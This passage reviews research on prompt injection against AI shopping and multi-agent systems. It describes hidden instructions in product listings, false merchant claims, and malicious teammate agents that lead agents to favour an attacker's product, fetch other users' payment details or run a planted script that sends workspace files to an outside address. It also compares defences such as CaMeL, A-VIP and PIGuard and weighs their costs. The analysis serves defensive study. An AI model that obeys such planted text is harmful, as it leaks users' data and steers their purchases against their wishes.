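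In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested that gap by asking a shopping agent for basketball shoes. Without an attack, the agent ranked sensible products first in all ten trials. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In another ten trials, a malicious user asked for other customers' data and got it twice. The mandates remained valid throughout because the signatures correctly authenticated a purchase that the attacker had already influenced.

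In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test with text controlled by a merchant. On the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use, the text got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90 per cent of trials. A second attack got the agent to build a different cart from the one the user had seen, and it succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. A third, which used a false claim about a product, succeeded in 73.3 per cent.

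AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates, such as a list of permitted payees or a range of amounts. But the sample agent for human-confirmed purchases omits those limits, so a developer who starts from it gets validly signed mandates without them.

Louck and colleagues built a defence, A-VIP, that ties each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each line of the cart to the listing on display. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. Neither study compared fraud with and without mandates, so the results do not show how much fraud AP2 prevents. AP2 should still stop anyone from altering an approved cart, which is useful in a dispute.

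### What the boundaries leave open

In the third shopping attack, the merchant made one false statement about stock or a product's lineage and gave the agent no instruction. The agent chose the more expensive of two products on display. The price was correct and the cart matched the listing, so the signed records contained no inconsistency for A-VIP to detect. A-VIP could only show the user the extra spending and ask for confirmation, which is unnecessary if the user sets a budget in advance. The expense company would have the same problem if a hotel falsely described a returned deposit as non-refundable, since the payment would pass every check on the account and the amount.

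A gate on tools also does not prevent harm done through words. Some of the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap aimed only to change the agent's reply. In the applicant case, multi-CaMeL would keep the data away from outsiders, but planted text could still make the reader's summary praise one candidate and omit another. The colleague on Slack would receive that summary through a permitted message. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money without any tool call.

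Boundaries are weaker when a model sets or adjusts them after reading the attacker's text. Mallick and colleagues considered having a model rewrite the rules whenever a plan changed, but rejected the idea because a malicious agent's output could then rewrite the rules too. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks adapted to DRIFT, a defence that uses a model to judge instructions during the task, succeeded more than twice as often as fixed attacks, though the rates were still under 10 per cent on the three main models. MasDrift's Source avoids most of this danger because its policy model never reads the invoices.

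However, writing the rules early works badly for vague requests. A user who tells an agent to do everything on an online to-do list lets anyone who can edit the list choose the agent's actions. A strict policy would either block most of the list or permit nearly anything. Ma and colleagues found that vague requests were the most vulnerable. Standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of them, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two kinds of more specific request.

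Finally, a check protects only what passes through it. AP2's agent looks up payment details before there is a cart, so no mandate can limit that step. IsolateGPT confines each tool to its own model, but Ji and colleagues found that it did not check the permissions of an extra model it used for the steps between tools. A planted document could therefore get IsolateGPT to open the front door. CaMeL's software can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the data affected the value only by determining which branch of the program ran, and multi-CaMeL inherits this weakness.

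### The case for training and detection

Critics can argue that strict separation stops users from completing some tasks every day, while most users seldom face an attack. This argument is stronger for the newest models. Without any added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in MultiAgentDojo and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 per cent, yet CaMeL reduced these two models' completion of maintenance tasks by 13.4 points. Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly every attack in the Trajectory Labs tests, even with permission checks off. Training needs no policy from the user, and a scan like the one in Claude Code's auto mode can add a warning without fixing the plan in advance.

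Good scores on fixed attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist determined attackers. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and they cite a large public competition in which every frontier model tested failed at least sometimes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning on the closely related AgentDojo, and it allowed 33.23 per cent of attacks. One model generation seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the reasoning setting explains much of it, a company that turns reasoning off to save money could lose most of its protection.

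The source of the text also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, but 65 per cent of attacks succeeded when it ran Magentic-One with a malicious agent on the team. Some of those attacks had mild aims, such as moving a step to another agent, but in 83 per cent of the relevant trials, the system ran a planted script that sent workspace files to an outside address. Training may teach a model to distrust instructions on web pages but not reports from other agents, which make up most of what an orchestrator reads in a multi-model system.

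False facts are even harder to defend against, because they contain no instruction for the model to reject. The false product claim worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. It worked on a model from another company only 1.2 per cent of the time, so training can apparently help. But they found that neither price nor vendor predicted which models would resist, so buyers have no easy way to choose a resistant model.

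Detection has done worse than training. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found that a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28 per cent of attacks adapted to the defence. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agent needed. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two other defences that restrict actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 points.

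As a rough calculation of when full separation is worth the money, suppose the expense company handles 10,000 claims a month, ten of them with planted text, and that multi-CaMeL fails on an extra 14 per cent of claims, as it did with the two strongest models. Staff would have to process 1,400 more claims at 5 dollars each, or 7,000 dollars a month. With Fable 5's undefended attack success rate of 1.5 per cent, separation would prevent 0.15 successful attacks a month, so it would save money only if each attack cost more than about 47,000 dollars. With GPT-4.1's rate of 36.1 per cent, the threshold is about 1,900 dollars, though somewhat higher in practice because weaker models fail on more extra tasks under multi-CaMeL.

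For travel claims, that favours a well-trained model without CaMeL. But the attack rate is not fixed, because attackers can reuse wording that works. If a fraud ring found a line that fooled the model half the time and put it on 1,000 receipts, separation would pay for itself at 14 dollars per attack. The company could protect itself against that line at much lower cost by taking the account number only from its employee records and letting the model read everything else freely. A false amount would still get through, but only up to the policy limit.
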